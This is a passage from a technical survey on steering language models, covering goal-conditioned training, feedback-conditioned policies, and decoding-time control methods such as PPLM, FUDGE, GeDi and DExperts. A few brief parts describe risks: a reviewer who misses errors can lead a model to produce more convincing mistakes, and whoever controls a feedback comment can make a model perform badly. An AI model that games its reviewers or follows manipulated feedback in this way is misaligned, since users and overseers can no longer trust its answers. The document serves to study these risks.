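Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 prompts and expressed each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's total. A 43-billion-parameter model fine-tuned without attribute labels reached 79.7%. Adding human attribute labels raised this to 96.2%, and the full method, SteerLM, reached 104.2%. The labels account for most of the gain, while step 4 added only half a point. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5. Twelve human judges also preferred SteerLM, but by a small margin, with overlapping confidence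 intervals.

Some attributes had a stronger effect than others. On prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased measured toxicity only from 0.063 to 0.104. With humour set to 9, the model told a joke on request, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. Because a malicious user could turn toxicity up, Dong and colleagues suggest letting most users control only some attributes.

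*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested scores. Its SteerLM 2.0 draws several responses from the trained model, then trains the model towards the distribution over responses that Bayes' rule gives for those scores. The original format is still used as a baseline. Castillo and colleagues followed it in 2026 for the version of Pythia that received lists of MANCELLE's units.

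### The bounded-learning effect

Li and colleagues argue that labels like Quark's limit a model. Their May 2026 paper covers offline fine-tuning, where the responses and scores are fixed in advance.

The bounded-learning effect is a model's pull towards the average quality of the training responses with a given label. Training gives every response in the top bin equal weight, so if their scores run from 0.82 to 1 and average 0.88, a perfectly fitted model's responses for that bin will also average 0.88. Ordinary fine-tuning on a selection of good responses has the same problem.

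They also give a bound for imperfect models, which has the same form as Russo's limit for success rates. If ε is the model's excess prediction loss on the responses for a goal, and scores can run from r_min to r_max, then:

|model's average score − bin's average score| ≤ (r_max − r_min) × √(ε/2)

A closer fit therefore moves the model's score towards the bin's average, whether it starts above or below. The bound applies only to the training prompts and doesn't limit how well the model does on new ones.

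### From "in this bin" to "at least this score"

Li and colleagues' remedy is to change the goal from a range to a minimum. A response then counts as a success for every threshold it reaches. The table shows three programs scored for efficiency, with invented bins that start at 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.82:

| Program's score | Goal with bins | Goals with thresholds | Goals left after filtering |
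|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Third bin | At least 0, 0.30, 0.50 | None |
| 0.74 | Fourth bin | At least 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.65 | At least 0.65 |
| 0.91 | Fifth bin | All five | At least 0.65, 0.82 |

The middling program would become three training examples with the same code but different goals. But almost every response meets the lowest thresholds, and nobody will ask the trained model for scores that low, so Li and colleagues keep only thresholds above the median score. With five equally full bins, this leaves two goals and the best 40% of the responses, so the middling program is excluded.

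They also write the goals as sentences. For code, they request a correct Python solution with an efficiency score greater than 0.82 and explain that 1 is the best possible score. A pretrained model has already learned what efficiency means and that 0.9 is more than 0.8, but it has to learn the meaning of a new token from scratch.

A minimum score has a precedent in upside-down reinforcement learning, where a command could specify a return above a given value. Using a minimum also doesn't remove the bound. The responses that score at least 0.82 are exactly the ones in the fifth bin, so a perfect fit to either goal gives the same average score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. Their claim, which only experiments can test, is that a model trained on several thresholds may learn what separates good responses from better ones and may apply it to new prompts.

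### How well threshold goals work

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 solutions to Python problems, using five bins and three training runs per method. The efficiency score compares a program's speed with that of reference solutions and is zero if the program fails its tests. Ordinary fine-tuning used the best-scoring 25% of the solutions:

| Method | Programs that pass | Efficiency score | Training time |
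|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.3% | 0.563 | 11.6 hours |
| Bins, as tokens | 71.8% | 0.650 | – |
| Bins, as sentences | 73.1% | 0.662 | – |
| Thresholds, as tokens | 76.4% | 0.676 | – |
| Thresholds, as sentences | 77.7% | 0.714 | 12.4 hours |
| Quark (online) | 81.3% | 0.730 | 20.8 hours |
| PPO (online) | 82.6% | 0.719 | 24.5 hours |

Thresholds and sentences each helped, and combining them worked best among the offline methods. Repeating good examples can't explain the gain, because the efficiency score was only 0.598 when Li and colleagues repeated them in the same way but left out the goals. The exact wording made little difference, since a shorter sentence with no explanation of the scale scored 0.703.

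Li and colleagues say that the advantage is greatest on difficult problems, which is true of the pass rate. The efficiency score, however, rose most on easy problems, from 0.673 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.922, compared with a rise from 0.452 to 0.545 on hard ones. The older binned tokens improved efficiency only on the easy problems. With a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, binned tokens scored 0.501, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning at 0.515, and threshold sentences scored 0.610.

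Two other experiments tested different kinds of goals. Putting exact scores in the sentences instead of bins lowered the efficiency score from 0.662 to 0.506, probably because each exact score has very few examples. In the other experiment, Li and colleagues asked the model at test time for scores above the highest training threshold. A request slightly above it improved the results a little, but higher requests made them worse, so the model can extrapolate only slightly.

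The online methods still did better because they keep generating and scoring new responses. Their lead was clear in pass rate but small in efficiency, where PPO's margin of 0.005 is less than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues suspect that this dataset favors offline training because its reference solutions range from slow to fast. The order was the same on a toxicity task, where the most toxic of five responses scored 0.139 on average after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.115 with threshold sentences, 0.107 with Quark and 0.102 with PPO. Offline training took a little over half as long as PPO on both tasks, and it doesn't require a way to score new responses.

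### Verbal feedback as the goal

A score leaves out most of what a reviewer might say. "Correct but long-winded" and "concise but full of typos" could both receive a score of 0.8. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) conditioned a model on written comments. Luo and colleagues developed this approach further in September 2025 and call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

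The target is again the Bayes' rule distribution, with a reviewer's comment c as the goal. Reinforcement learning could aim for it by using log p(c|x) as the reward, but nobody can calculate p(c|x), the probability that a person would write that comment about response x. Developers can only collect comments that people write. Luo and colleagues therefore minimise the KL divergence in the other direction, from the target to the model, which requires only pairs of responses and comments. In practice, this is ordinary next-token training with the comment placed before the task.

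Training has an offline and an online stage:

1. Offline, the base model writes eight responses to each problem. Luo and colleagues choose one correct and one incorrect response, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, comments on both in the style of a professional reviewer. The model learns to produce each response from the problem and its comment.
2. Online, the model receives a problem and a favourable comment, such as one that praises clear and accurate reasoning, and writes four responses. GPT-5-nano comments on these afresh, and the model trains on the new comments.

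The second stage is hindsight relabelling. If the model aims for praise but makes a mistake, its attempt becomes an example of a response that earns criticism.

Luo and colleagues expect the model to combine what it learns from mixed comments. From "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong", it might learn to be both correct and concise, much as an image generator can draw a surfing banana without having seen one. Their main tests don't isolate this ability, because the favourable comments came from a pool collected during the first stage.

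### Comparison with training on scores

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and compared feedback-conditional policies with two methods that use scores. One was fine-tuning on correct responses only. The other was GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that judges each response against others to the same prompt. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks:

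| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct responses only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct responses, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In offline training, conditioning on comments did slightly worse than discarding the wrong answers. With the online stage added, it matched GRPO. The 0.3-point lead in mathematics is too small to matter, since changing the number of training updates after each round of sampling moved the result from 35.3% to 38.7%.

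Luo and colleagues present the method as free of scalar rewards and verifiers, but their experiments used both to prepare the data. GPT-5-nano was given the reference answer when it wrote its comments, and its numerical scores determined which comments went into the favourable pool. The results show that a model can learn from comments informed by the right answer, but comments from people who don't know the answer would be a harder test. In a partial check with comments in the style of ordinary users, which were vaguer and more emotional, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8%.

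On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the trained model got 68.5% right when given a favourable comment and 17.1% when given one that called the response incoherent and incomplete. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen scored about 76–78% whatever comment it was told to expect. Training on bad responses therefore taught the model to write them on request, but it still beat the base model's 63.8% when asked for good ones.

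In the online stage, requests for brevity made responses shorter and shorter and training unstable. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which short responses earn praise for being concise and the model then learns to write even shorter ones. Removing comments about length fixed the problem.

### What happens when the feedback is wrong?

The same loop can make mistakes more common if a reviewer fails to notice them. Suppose a model's answers are 50% right, 10% wrong but convincing, and 40% obviously wrong. A reviewer praises 90% of the right answers, 95% of the convincing mistakes and 10% of the obvious ones. By Bayes' rule, asking the model for praised answers raises the share of right answers to 77% and the share of convincing mistakes to 16%. A second round raises them to 81% and 18%. The improvement in overall accuracy could hide the near doubling of convincing mistakes.

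Wrong comments can also do damage when the model is in use. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. Many of the systems they cover learn from a critique of a first draft together with the corrected version. If the critique always leads to a better draft, training gives the model no examples of when to reject one. In Luo and colleagues' setup, the comment instead describes the response the model is about to write, but the drop to 17.1% suggests that anyone who controls the comment could make the model perform badly. Tayal and colleagues recommend recording where feedback comes from so that a system can decide how far to trust it.

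Other methods use comments without treating them as goals. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) treats feedback as information about whether an attempt succeeded and uses it to work out which parts of a failed attempt to change, whereas a feedback-conditional policy learns only that the whole attempt led to that comment. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to predict the critique of its own response, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Prediction alone can fail badly if the comments are vague. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to predict their short comments, its average mathematics score fell to 9.1%.

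### Goals inside a reward model

A goal can also be a point in a reward model's internal representation. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model so that its internal state partway through a good response resembles its state later in the same response and differs from its states in a bad one. They averaged the final states of many good responses to get a goal state, and estimated how likely an unfinished response is to turn out well from the similarity between its current state and the goal state.

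This training made the reward model better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, raising AUROC by up to 0.09 on mathematics benchmarks. Nath and colleagues also used the goal state by itself to filter solutions. They took 50 solutions to each problem in the MATH benchmark, discarded those whose similarity to the goal state fell below zero, and chose the most common answer among the rest. This raised accuracy from 55.6% to 59.6%. Stopping the discarded solutions as soon as their similarity fell below zero would have saved about 55% of the tokens.

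They also used the similarity to choose between candidate continuations as Llama 3 generated text, with a goal state averaged from 20 highly rated responses. GPT-4 judged the results more helpful than those of a version of the model fine-tuned on the same 20 responses in 54.8% of comparisons.

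## How does plug-and-play control steer a model without retraining it?

Nath and colleagues did not change Llama 3's weights, but used a separate score to choose among its candidate continuations. Many plug-and-play methods work similarly, while others change the model's internal activations or revise a complete draft. They all need an estimate of how well the text will meet the goal, and most need it long before the text is complete.

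### One token in PPLM

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) changes a model's stored representation of the text so far. Dathathri and colleagues built it around GPT-2 medium, a transformer. At every layer, a transformer stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. To predict the next token, it compares the current position with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match most closely. Earlier text affects later tokens only through these keys and values, so changing them is enough to change what the model writes next.

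Call the full set of keys and values the history, H. PPLM produces one token as follows:

1. GPT-2 runs forward as usual and gives a distribution for the next token.
2. The attribute classifier uses this output to estimate log p(g|x), the log probability that the text meets the goal.
3. A backward pass through the network calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the history would change the estimate.
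4. The algorithm shifts the history a small step in the direction that raises the estimate. It then repeats steps 1 to 4 with the shifted history, usually for 3 to 10 updates in all.
5. GPT-2 runs forward with the final history, and the algorithm draws the next token from the new distribution.

The update in step 4 is:

ΔH ← ΔH + α × ∇ log p(g|H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(g|H + ΔH)‖^γ

ΔH is the total change to the history and starts at zero, ∇ is the gradient, and α is the step size. Dividing the gradient by its length raised to the power γ evens out the size of the steps.

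When the goal is a topic, log p(g|x) is the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the words on the topic's list. If the words on a list for space together receive 1% of the next-token probability, the value is −4.6, and if they receive 5%, it is −3.0. Because the update changes the model's internal representation, it also makes related words outside the list more likely. In one sample on science, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before it used any word from the list.

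For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on the average of GPT-2's internal representations of the text. The classifier also takes a representation of the next token as input, but drawing a token at random breaks the chain of calculations needed for the gradient, so they used an average of all possible tokens' vectors, weighted by probability. This makes the gradient approximate, since the average doesn't correspond to any real token.

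### How PPLM keeps the text fluent

Following only the classifier's gradient soon produces text that reads badly even though the classifier scores it highly. Uber's 2019 blog post *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* gives the example "great great great great great" for a positive sentiment goal. PPLM uses two methods to prevent this.

The first is a KL penalty. Each update also tries to keep the new next-token distribution close to the original one, and Dathathri and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 on this penalty generally worked well. The other device blends the original distribution p with the steered one, p̃, just before drawing the token:

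final distribution ∝ p̃^c × p^(1−c)

Plug and Play Language Models sets c, the weight on the steered probability, between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose steering raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.2. With c at 0.9, the blend gives 0.2^0.9 × 0.001^0.1, or about 0.12 before rescaling. Blending therefore only moderately holds back words that are unlikely under the original model.

The name and the approach come from image generation. In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues published Plug & Play Generative Networks, which combined a fixed image generator with a separate classifier to produce images with chosen attributes. Their sampler was based on Langevin dynamics, which takes steps towards higher probability and adds random noise so that the samples vary instead of always heading for the most probable one. PPLM follows gradients in a similar way, but its update formula has no noise term, so its variety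 comes from drawing each token at random.

### The original tests of PPLM

Dathathri and colleagues tested seven topics with 20 opening phrases, and positive and negative sentiment with 15. They compared GPT-2 alone with versions that added gradient updates, ranking or both. Ranking means writing several samples, discarding repetitive ones and keeping the one that the attribute classifier scores highest. People judged whether each text matched the goal and rated its fluency from 1 to 5:

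| Version | On topic | Fluency | Intended sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Updates and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

On topics, most of the improvement came from the updates, because GPT-2 rarely wrote about the chosen topic on its own and so produced few good samples to rank. On sentiment, the updates alone did no better than ranking and made the text clearly less fluent. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, probably because the updates produced more samples with the right sentiment and ranking removed many of the bad ones. In direct comparisons with the larger CTRL model, the full method scored 56% on topic and 70% on sentiment, while CTRL scored 50% and 77%.

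PPLM can also steer a model away from toxic text by following the gradient of a toxicity classifier downwards. On prompts that an attack algorithm generated to draw out racist text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Results were mixed on ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group. The toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

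PPLM is very slow. Ten updates for a single token require ten forward and ten backward passes, and a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so the total is roughly 30 times the usual work. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured 3.1 seconds per token with the largest GPT-2 model, compared with 0.06 for the model alone. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, measured a larger difference on a smaller model, where a continuation of up to 20 tokens took 25.4 seconds with PPLM and 0.094 without it. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, calculated that PPLM takes only four times as much computation as ordinary generation. That would be consistent with one update per token, so the measured times are a better guide to how people used the method.

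The fluency devices also fail at times. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to steer GPT-2 towards positive sentiment, the average perplexity of its text rose from 29 to 142. Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts a text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. Liu and colleagues traced the rise to occasional outputs with extremely high perplexity, which suggests that those texts had broken down completely.

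### Reweighting next-token probabilities

Most later methods avoid gradients during generation. The table lists the main kinds, along with the access each one needs to the base model and the work it adds:

| Method | What it changes | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Stored keys and values | Activations and gradients | Several forward and backward passes per token |
| FUDGE | Next-token probabilities | Output probabilities | A small classifier, run on up to 200 candidates per token |
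| GeDi | Next-token probabilities | Output probabilities | Two passes of a smaller language model per token |
| DExperts | Next-token probabilities | Output probabilities | One pass of each of two language models per token |
| Value-guided decoding | Next-token probabilities, or the choice between short blocks | Output probabilities or samples | A value model, usually run on several candidates |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Which unfinished drafts continue | The ability to continue any draft | Several drafts, scored at intervals |
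| Energy-based sampling | A whole text, as vectors | Gradients | Many passes over the whole text |
| Activation steering | Activations at chosen layers | Activations | One vector addition per layer and token |
| Guided text diffusion | Partly masked drafts of the whole text | Predictions for the masked positions | Several drafts, sometimes over several rounds |

FUDGE, short for "Future Discriminators for Generation", applies Bayes' rule to each token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write the rule as:

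p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, g) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × p(g | x₁…xₜ)

The base model supplies the first factor, and a classifier supplies the second, the probability that the finished text will meet the goal if it begins with x₁…xₜ. To train the classifier to predict this from unfinished text, Yang and Klein cut each training text off after every token and give each piece the label of the whole text. They run the classifier only on the 200 tokens to which the base model assigns the highest probability, because running it on the full vocabulary would take too long.

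Yang and Klein tested this ability to plan by having GPT-2 complete rhyming couplets, with separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings. Given a line ending in "I fear", the system chose "pretty" after seven syllables of its reply, which left room for "clear" as the tenth. About 44% of its lines met all three conditions, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM failed because its small classifiers use GPT-2's last layer, where information about metre and rhyme may be hard to find. Their own classifiers work directly on the text.

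Because of the approximations, FUDGE can't guarantee the result. Its classifier can also narrow the choice of words. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Palette of Language Models* that classifiers often rely on a few telltale words, so they pull the text towards those words and make it less varied. Yang and Klein tried an extreme case, in which they raised the probability of a topic's listed words directly, without looking ahead. The model often just repeated the list.

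GeDi reduces the cost of judging every candidate. Instead of an ordinary classifier, Krause and colleagues use a small language model trained with control codes, like CTRL, and run it once with the code for the goal and once with the opposite code. Each pass gives probabilities for the entire vocabulary. If both codes are equally likely in advance, Bayes' rule gives:

p(g | x₁…xₜ) = p(x₁…xₜ | g) / ( p(x₁…xₜ | g) + p(x₁…xₜ | not g) )

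Krause and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10,000 times less computation than running a classifier on every token in the vocabulary. The comparison also cancels out what the two codes have in common. A model trained on positive and negative film reviews assigns high probability to words like "cinematic" under both codes, so the comparison barely raises the probability of those words, and the steered model can stay on subjects other than film.

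GeDi then multiplies the base model's probabilities by p(g | x₁…xₜ)^ω. With ω = 1 this would be Bayes' rule, but Liu and colleagues used the recommended value of 30. With ω = 30, the multiplier for a token that gives the text a 60% chance of meeting the goal is about 240 times as large as for one that gives it a 50% chance. Krause and colleagues also divide log probabilities by the length of the text, which weakens each token's effect and partly offsets the high exponent. Small errors in the small model's estimates can still change the output substantially.

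DExperts ("Decoding-time Experts") skips the step of estimating p(g|x). Liu and colleagues fine-tune one small model on text with the desired property, the expert, and another on text with the opposite property, the anti-expert. They then combine the three models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. In terms of probabilities, each token's base probability is multiplied by (p⁺/p⁻)^α. Suppose the prompt is "The food was" and only three words can follow:

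| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio p⁺/p⁻ | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1/6 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| great | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

For "great" with α = 1, the product is 0.20 × 6 = 1.2. The products for all three words add up to 1.58, so the new probability of "great" is 1.2/1.58, or about 0.76. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, the ratio is squared.

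This calculation can score rare words too highly. If the base model gave "superb" a probability of only 0.0001, but the expert gave it 0.03 and the anti-expert 0.0001, the ratio of expert to anti-expert would be 300. With α = 2, "superb" would overtake "great". Liu and colleagues therefore remove the base model's unlikely tokens before adding the experts' scores.

DExperts also works when a company reveals only part of a model's output. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 showed only the 100 most likely tokens, but using DExperts to choose among them still made GPT-3 much less toxic. The experts need little data. Three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments already had a substantial effect. With GPT-2 large, generation took 2 to 3.5 times as long as usual, depending on the size of the experts.

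Strong steering can override the content. When Liu and colleagues used DExperts to rewrite sentences more positively, a review that praised the food but complained about rude staff became "A very nice restaurant". Steering away from a property is weaker than steering towards its opposite. With only a negative anti-expert, prompts that normally led to negative text produced positive continuations 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the full method.

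### Learned values for unfinished text

Many goals come as a reward model's score instead of a label. The July 2026 version of *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives the general rule for using such a score at each token, a token-by-token version of reward tilting. The rule multiplies each token's base probability by exp(w × r), where r scores the text up to and including that token and w is the guidance strength. Getting a meaningful score for an unfinished sentence is difficult.

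Deng and Raffel train the reward model to predict the final score after every token, giving more weight to later tokens, where prediction is easier. The reward model processes text in one direction only, so it can save its earlier calculations and process just the new token for each candidate. The added computation depends mainly on the relative sizes of the reward model and the model it guides. Guiding GPT-2 large with the smallest GPT-2 more than triples the computation, but guiding the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with it adds about 3%.

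In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) define the score as a value function, which is the average reward the base model would get if it finished the text from this point. If a half-written reply would get a reward of 0.9 in 60% of cases and 0.1 in the rest, its value is 0.58. They train a small model to estimate this value in two ways. The first trains it to predict the reward of a single sampled ending, as in FUDGE. The second, which works like Q-learning, trains each estimate to match the average of the estimates one token later.

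In experiments, choosing between short blocks of text can work better than adjusting every token. The base model writes K candidate blocks of up to 32 tokens, and a value model picks the best one before the next block begins. When the goal was longer replies, six candidates per block did about as well as writing 50 complete replies and keeping the longest. When the goal was helpful and harmless replies, token-by-token steering barely improved on training methods such as PPO. Choosing between blocks helped substantially but did not match picking the best of K complete replies.

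The value models' limited accuracy may explain this. Given two complete replies, they picked the human-preferred one about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from and 50% for guessing. Errors of this size do more damage when they affect every token. The value models transferred well, though. One trained with the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 also steered larger versions without further training.

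In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) examine whether a value model needs to act on every token. They steer only where the base model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution, which is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when several are plausible. Steering 20–80% of the tokens gave the best balance between quality and computation. Always steering the first part of a reply helped less consistently, although earlier work had suggested that the opening matters most.

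Hu and colleagues' tests also show what happens when a reward model trained on complete replies scores incomplete ones. Without steering, Qwen3-1.7B had an average helpfulness score of 1.81. The score fell to −9.57 when this kind of reward model guided each token, and rose to 5.53 when their value model did.

Hu and colleagues attribute part of this gain to a new training objective. The older objective trains a model to predict the final reward after every token, which gives all parts of a reply the same target. In practice, their models then gave nearly the same value to every token. They instead require only that the values average out to the final reward. Mudgal and colleagues had shown that the older objective leads to the right value function if the training replies come from the base model, so the problem lies more in limited or mismatched data than in the objective itself. The new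 objective doesn't determine a single set of values, because many different sets have the same average.

Hu and colleagues report that steering 20% of tokens made pretrained Qwen3 models score at least as well as extensively fine-tuned versions. They trained the value model with one Skywork reward model and graded the replies with another, to avoid rewarding tricks that work on only one of them. But the two reward models belong to the same family, so they may still share some errors.

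Some recent methods avoid scoring candidates separately by using a language model as the reward model. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model guides larger models that answer questions about images. For each token, the system runs both models once, raises the small model's probabilities to a chosen power, and multiplies them by the large model's. Unlike in FUDGE and GeDi, the two models can divide text into tokens differently, because the system converts the small model's tokens into the large model's format, though only the most likely ones.

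### Choosing among several drafts

The simplest method that scores only whole texts is to sample K of them and keep the one with the highest reward. This method, called best-of-K, needs no access to the model beyond its samples. It also stays close to the base model, with a KL divergence of at most log K − (K − 1)/K, which is about 2.9 for 50 samples. However, it uses as much computation on drafts that start badly as on promising ones.

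Sequential Monte Carlo uses the same effort more selectively. It writes several drafts in parallel, known as particles, and regularly replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. Dang and colleagues give the weight of each draft after a new step as:

weight = exp( (new estimated reward − old estimated reward) / β )

Suppose four drafts all have an estimated reward of 0.5, and the next sentence changes the estimates to 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With β = 0.2, the weights are 7.4, 1.6, 1 and 0.2. The algorithm then draws four drafts in proportion to these weights, so on average about three of the four are copies of the first draft and about one comes from the other three drafts. Each copy then continues separately.

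The final texts follow the tilted distribution from the first section only if the estimated reward of an unfinished draft is β log E[exp(r/β)], where E averages over the base model's possible completions. For the half-written reply that earns a reward of 0.9 in 60% of cases and 0.1 otherwise, this gives 0.80 instead of the plain average of 0.58. The same formula was misleading in the gambling game because it treated the coin as something the player could control. Here the uncertainty comes from the model's later tokens, which the algorithm can still influence.

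Sequential Monte Carlo approaches the tilted distribution when it has enough drafts. If there are only a few, one draft often receives almost all the weight, and soon every surviving draft shares the same beginning. If the reward estimate missed a mistake in that beginning, every draft keeps it. Dang and colleagues cite two recent uses with ordinary language models. Loula and colleagues (2025) used the method to enforce constraints on syntax and meaning, and Zhao and colleagues (2024) added learned estimates of how a draft will turn out.

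Energy-based methods treat the whole text as something to adjust. They combine fluency and the goal into a single number, the energy E(y), which is low for good texts. The text starts as a sequence of continuous vectors, y, and the algorithm repeats a Langevin step many times:

y ← y − η∇E(y) + √(2η) × random noise

Here η is the step size. At the end, the algorithm converts each vector into a token. Every step can change any position, so the ending can influence the opening, which token-by-token methods allow only by predicting what comes later. But the vectors may end up between tokens, and rounding them to actual tokens can damage the fluency and the desired property. Yang, Huang and colleagues add that the text takes many rounds to settle and that the terms in the energy need careful tuning. BOLT, an attempt at a faster method, went back to generating text from left to right and adjusted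 a set of biases on the model's token scores instead.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering changes the model's internal state, as PPLM does, but it works out the change in advance. A common recipe has three steps:

1. Run the model on texts that have the desired property and on similar texts that lack it, and record its activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the second group's average activation from the first group's to get a steering vector v.
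3. During generation, replace the activation h at that layer with h + c × v for each new token.

The method adds a vector to the model's activations, scaled by a guidance strength c. A positive c strengthens the target property, a negative c suppresses it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The method needs access to the activations but no gradients, and adding the vector takes almost no time.

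The recipe assumes that a property corresponds to roughly the same direction in the activations whatever the text is about. The vector also captures anything else that differs between the two groups of texts. If the polite examples are longer than the rude ones, the vector may make the model's output longer as well as more polite. And since the same vector is applied at every token, it keeps changing the activations even when the text already has the property. A large c can move the activations far from any that occur in normal use, which makes the text repetitive or incoherent.

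A newer approach replaces the fixed vector with a trained module that responds to the text. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) adds such a module to a frozen model and keeps its representation of values separate from the calculations the model uses for the task. The module reduced scores for harmful output by more than 70% across several model sizes while the text remained fluent. However, it requires a separate training run and extra computation during generation, and the paper lists efficiency at large scale as an open problem.

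### Guiding text diffusion

Diffusion language models start with a sequence of masks and fill it in over several steps, rather than generating text from left to right. At each step they predict all the missing tokens but keep only some of them, so every intermediate stage is a rough draft of the whole text, including the end. A classifier or reward model can score this draft once the remaining gaps are filled with the model's current predictions.

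This gives the guidance a better view of where the text is heading, but in the standard process a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in. A bad choice in an early step, when most of the text is still masked and reward estimates are least reliable, then affects the whole result. Some methods put masks back over parts of the text so that the model can try them again. Dang and colleagues instead run the entire process several times and use each result to guide the next run:

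1. The model fills in one complete text without guidance. The algorithm stores every intermediate stage as the reference.
2. It starts several new drafts from a fully masked sequence. At each step it weights these drafts and the matching stage of the reference, using the same formula as sequential Monte Carlo.
3. It draws the next set of drafts according to the weights but always keeps the reference as one of them.
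4. At the end, it draws one of the finished texts in proportion to exp(r/β), makes it the new reference and returns to step 2.

Keeping the reference protects a good text from being lost when the estimates are noisy. Repeating the process also lets the model reconsider decisions from the first step. Dang and colleagues found that extra rounds still helped after adding parallel drafts had stopped making much difference.

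On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method beat sequential Monte Carlo by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points for the same amount of computation. The lead grew to between 1.1 and 2.8 points when the algorithm stopped as soon as an answer's reward passed a threshold, which left more computation for harder problems. With this early stopping, raising accuracy from 90.1% to 94.5% took more than eight times as much computation, from the equivalent of 2.9 drafts per problem to 24.8.

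## How is plug-and-play control related to goal conditioning?

Most of the methods in the last section estimate the chance that the finished text will meet the goal, given what the model has written so far. A model trained with goal signals doesn't calculate this chance separately, but its predictions include it. Applying Bayes' rule to a single token shows how.

### Bayes' rule for one token

Write h for the text so far, v for a possible next token and g for the goal. There are two ways to work out the probability that the base model writes v next and goes on to meet the goal. One is to multiply the probability of v by the chance of success after v, which gives p(v|h) × p(g|h, v). The other is to multiply the chance of success before the choice by the probability of v among successful texts, which gives p(g|h) × p(v|h, g). The two products are equal, so:

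p(v|h, g) = p(v|h) × p(g|h, v) / p(g|h)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This formula is Russo's formula for success conditioning, with p(g|h, v) in place of Q and p(g|h) in place of V. When we multiply it over all the tokens in a text, each denominator after the first cancels the success probability from the step before. The product is p(x) p(g|x) / p(g), which is Bayes' rule for the whole text.

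A conditioned model learns p(v|h, g) directly from labelled examples. A plug-and-play method takes p(v|h) from the base model and estimates p(g|h, v) with a separate component. With the same base model, both are meant to approximate the same distribution.

### Why unfinished text needs its own classifier

Suppose a base model writes two-word reviews that start with "not" or "very" equally often. After "not" it writes "bad" 80% of the time and "good" 20%, and after "very" it writes "bad" 60% of the time and "good" 40%. The goal is a positive review, so "not bad" and "very good" succeed and the other two fail.

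The chance of success is 0.8 after "not" and 0.4 after "very". Multiplying each by 0.5 and rescaling gives "not" a probability of 0.67. A classifier trained only on finished reviews has never had to judge a single word. It might rate "not" as 10% likely to be positive because the word sounds negative, and "very" as 50% likely:

| Score given to the first word | "not" | "very" | Resulting probability of "not" |
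|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the finished review is positive | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Guess by a classifier for finished reviews | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Score of the best possible ending | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

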